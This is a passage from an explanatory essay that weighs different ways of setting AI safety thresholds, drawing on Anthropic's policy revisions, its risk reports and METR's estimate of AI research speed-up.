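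The mild consequences may have made the announcement easier. Karnofsky predicted that companies would be more honest about danger if a bad finding didn't halt their work, and Anthropic declared that it had met a threshold when it could have used the measurements to argue that it hadn't. Other possible explanations are that investors can sue over misleading statements in a prospectus, and that METR had just told the public that the speed had probably doubled.

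### What each position can claim

The 2025 safeguards are the best evidence for supporters of decisive thresholds. Anthropic says the requirement made it develop better filters for dangerous content, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy. Supporters can also point out that Anthropic wrote, reworded and judged the factor-of-two threshold itself, so the problems with that threshold don't show how a limit run by a regulator would work. But a regulator would have faced the same wide range of estimates, and could have settled the case only by deciding in advance that a company fails when the evidence is unclear.

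METR's July finding gives more support to people who prefer judgement informed by numbers. The evaluators could agree that the risk of catastrophe was low while remaining unsure about the threshold. They used the estimated speed as evidence and didn't need to know whether it was 1.9 or 2.1. But Anthropic's judgement in the first risk report rested on a poor survey, and its managers could have acted on that judgement without waiting for METR.

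Critics of box-ticking can cite the hurried quarterly tests, but they have less evidence that Anthropic shaped its measurements to stay below a limit. The strongest evidence for that is the public wording of the August report, though METR found the more revealing estimate in a document that Anthropic chose to share.

The policy's changelog is the strongest support for auditable criteria. Because Anthropic recorded its revisions, anyone can see that it changed the wording of the threshold for automated research a week before the assessment date for the models in its August report. This doesn't prove that the change was self-serving, but the company has to explain it. The record covers the evidence less well than the rules. The July revision also reduced the number of employees guaranteed to see the full risk reports, from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200. Anthropic relies on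 those employees to object if the public version leaves out too much.

This evidence comes from one company, and much of it from the company's own account. Nobody knows whether Anthropic would have built the same filters without a threshold, because there is no similar company without one for comparison. A threshold based on a test that outsiders can repeat might have caused less trouble than one based on the speed of AI progress. Anthropic has published more about its mistakes than the law required, so its thresholds could look worse than those of competitors that published less, simply because more of its mistakes are known.
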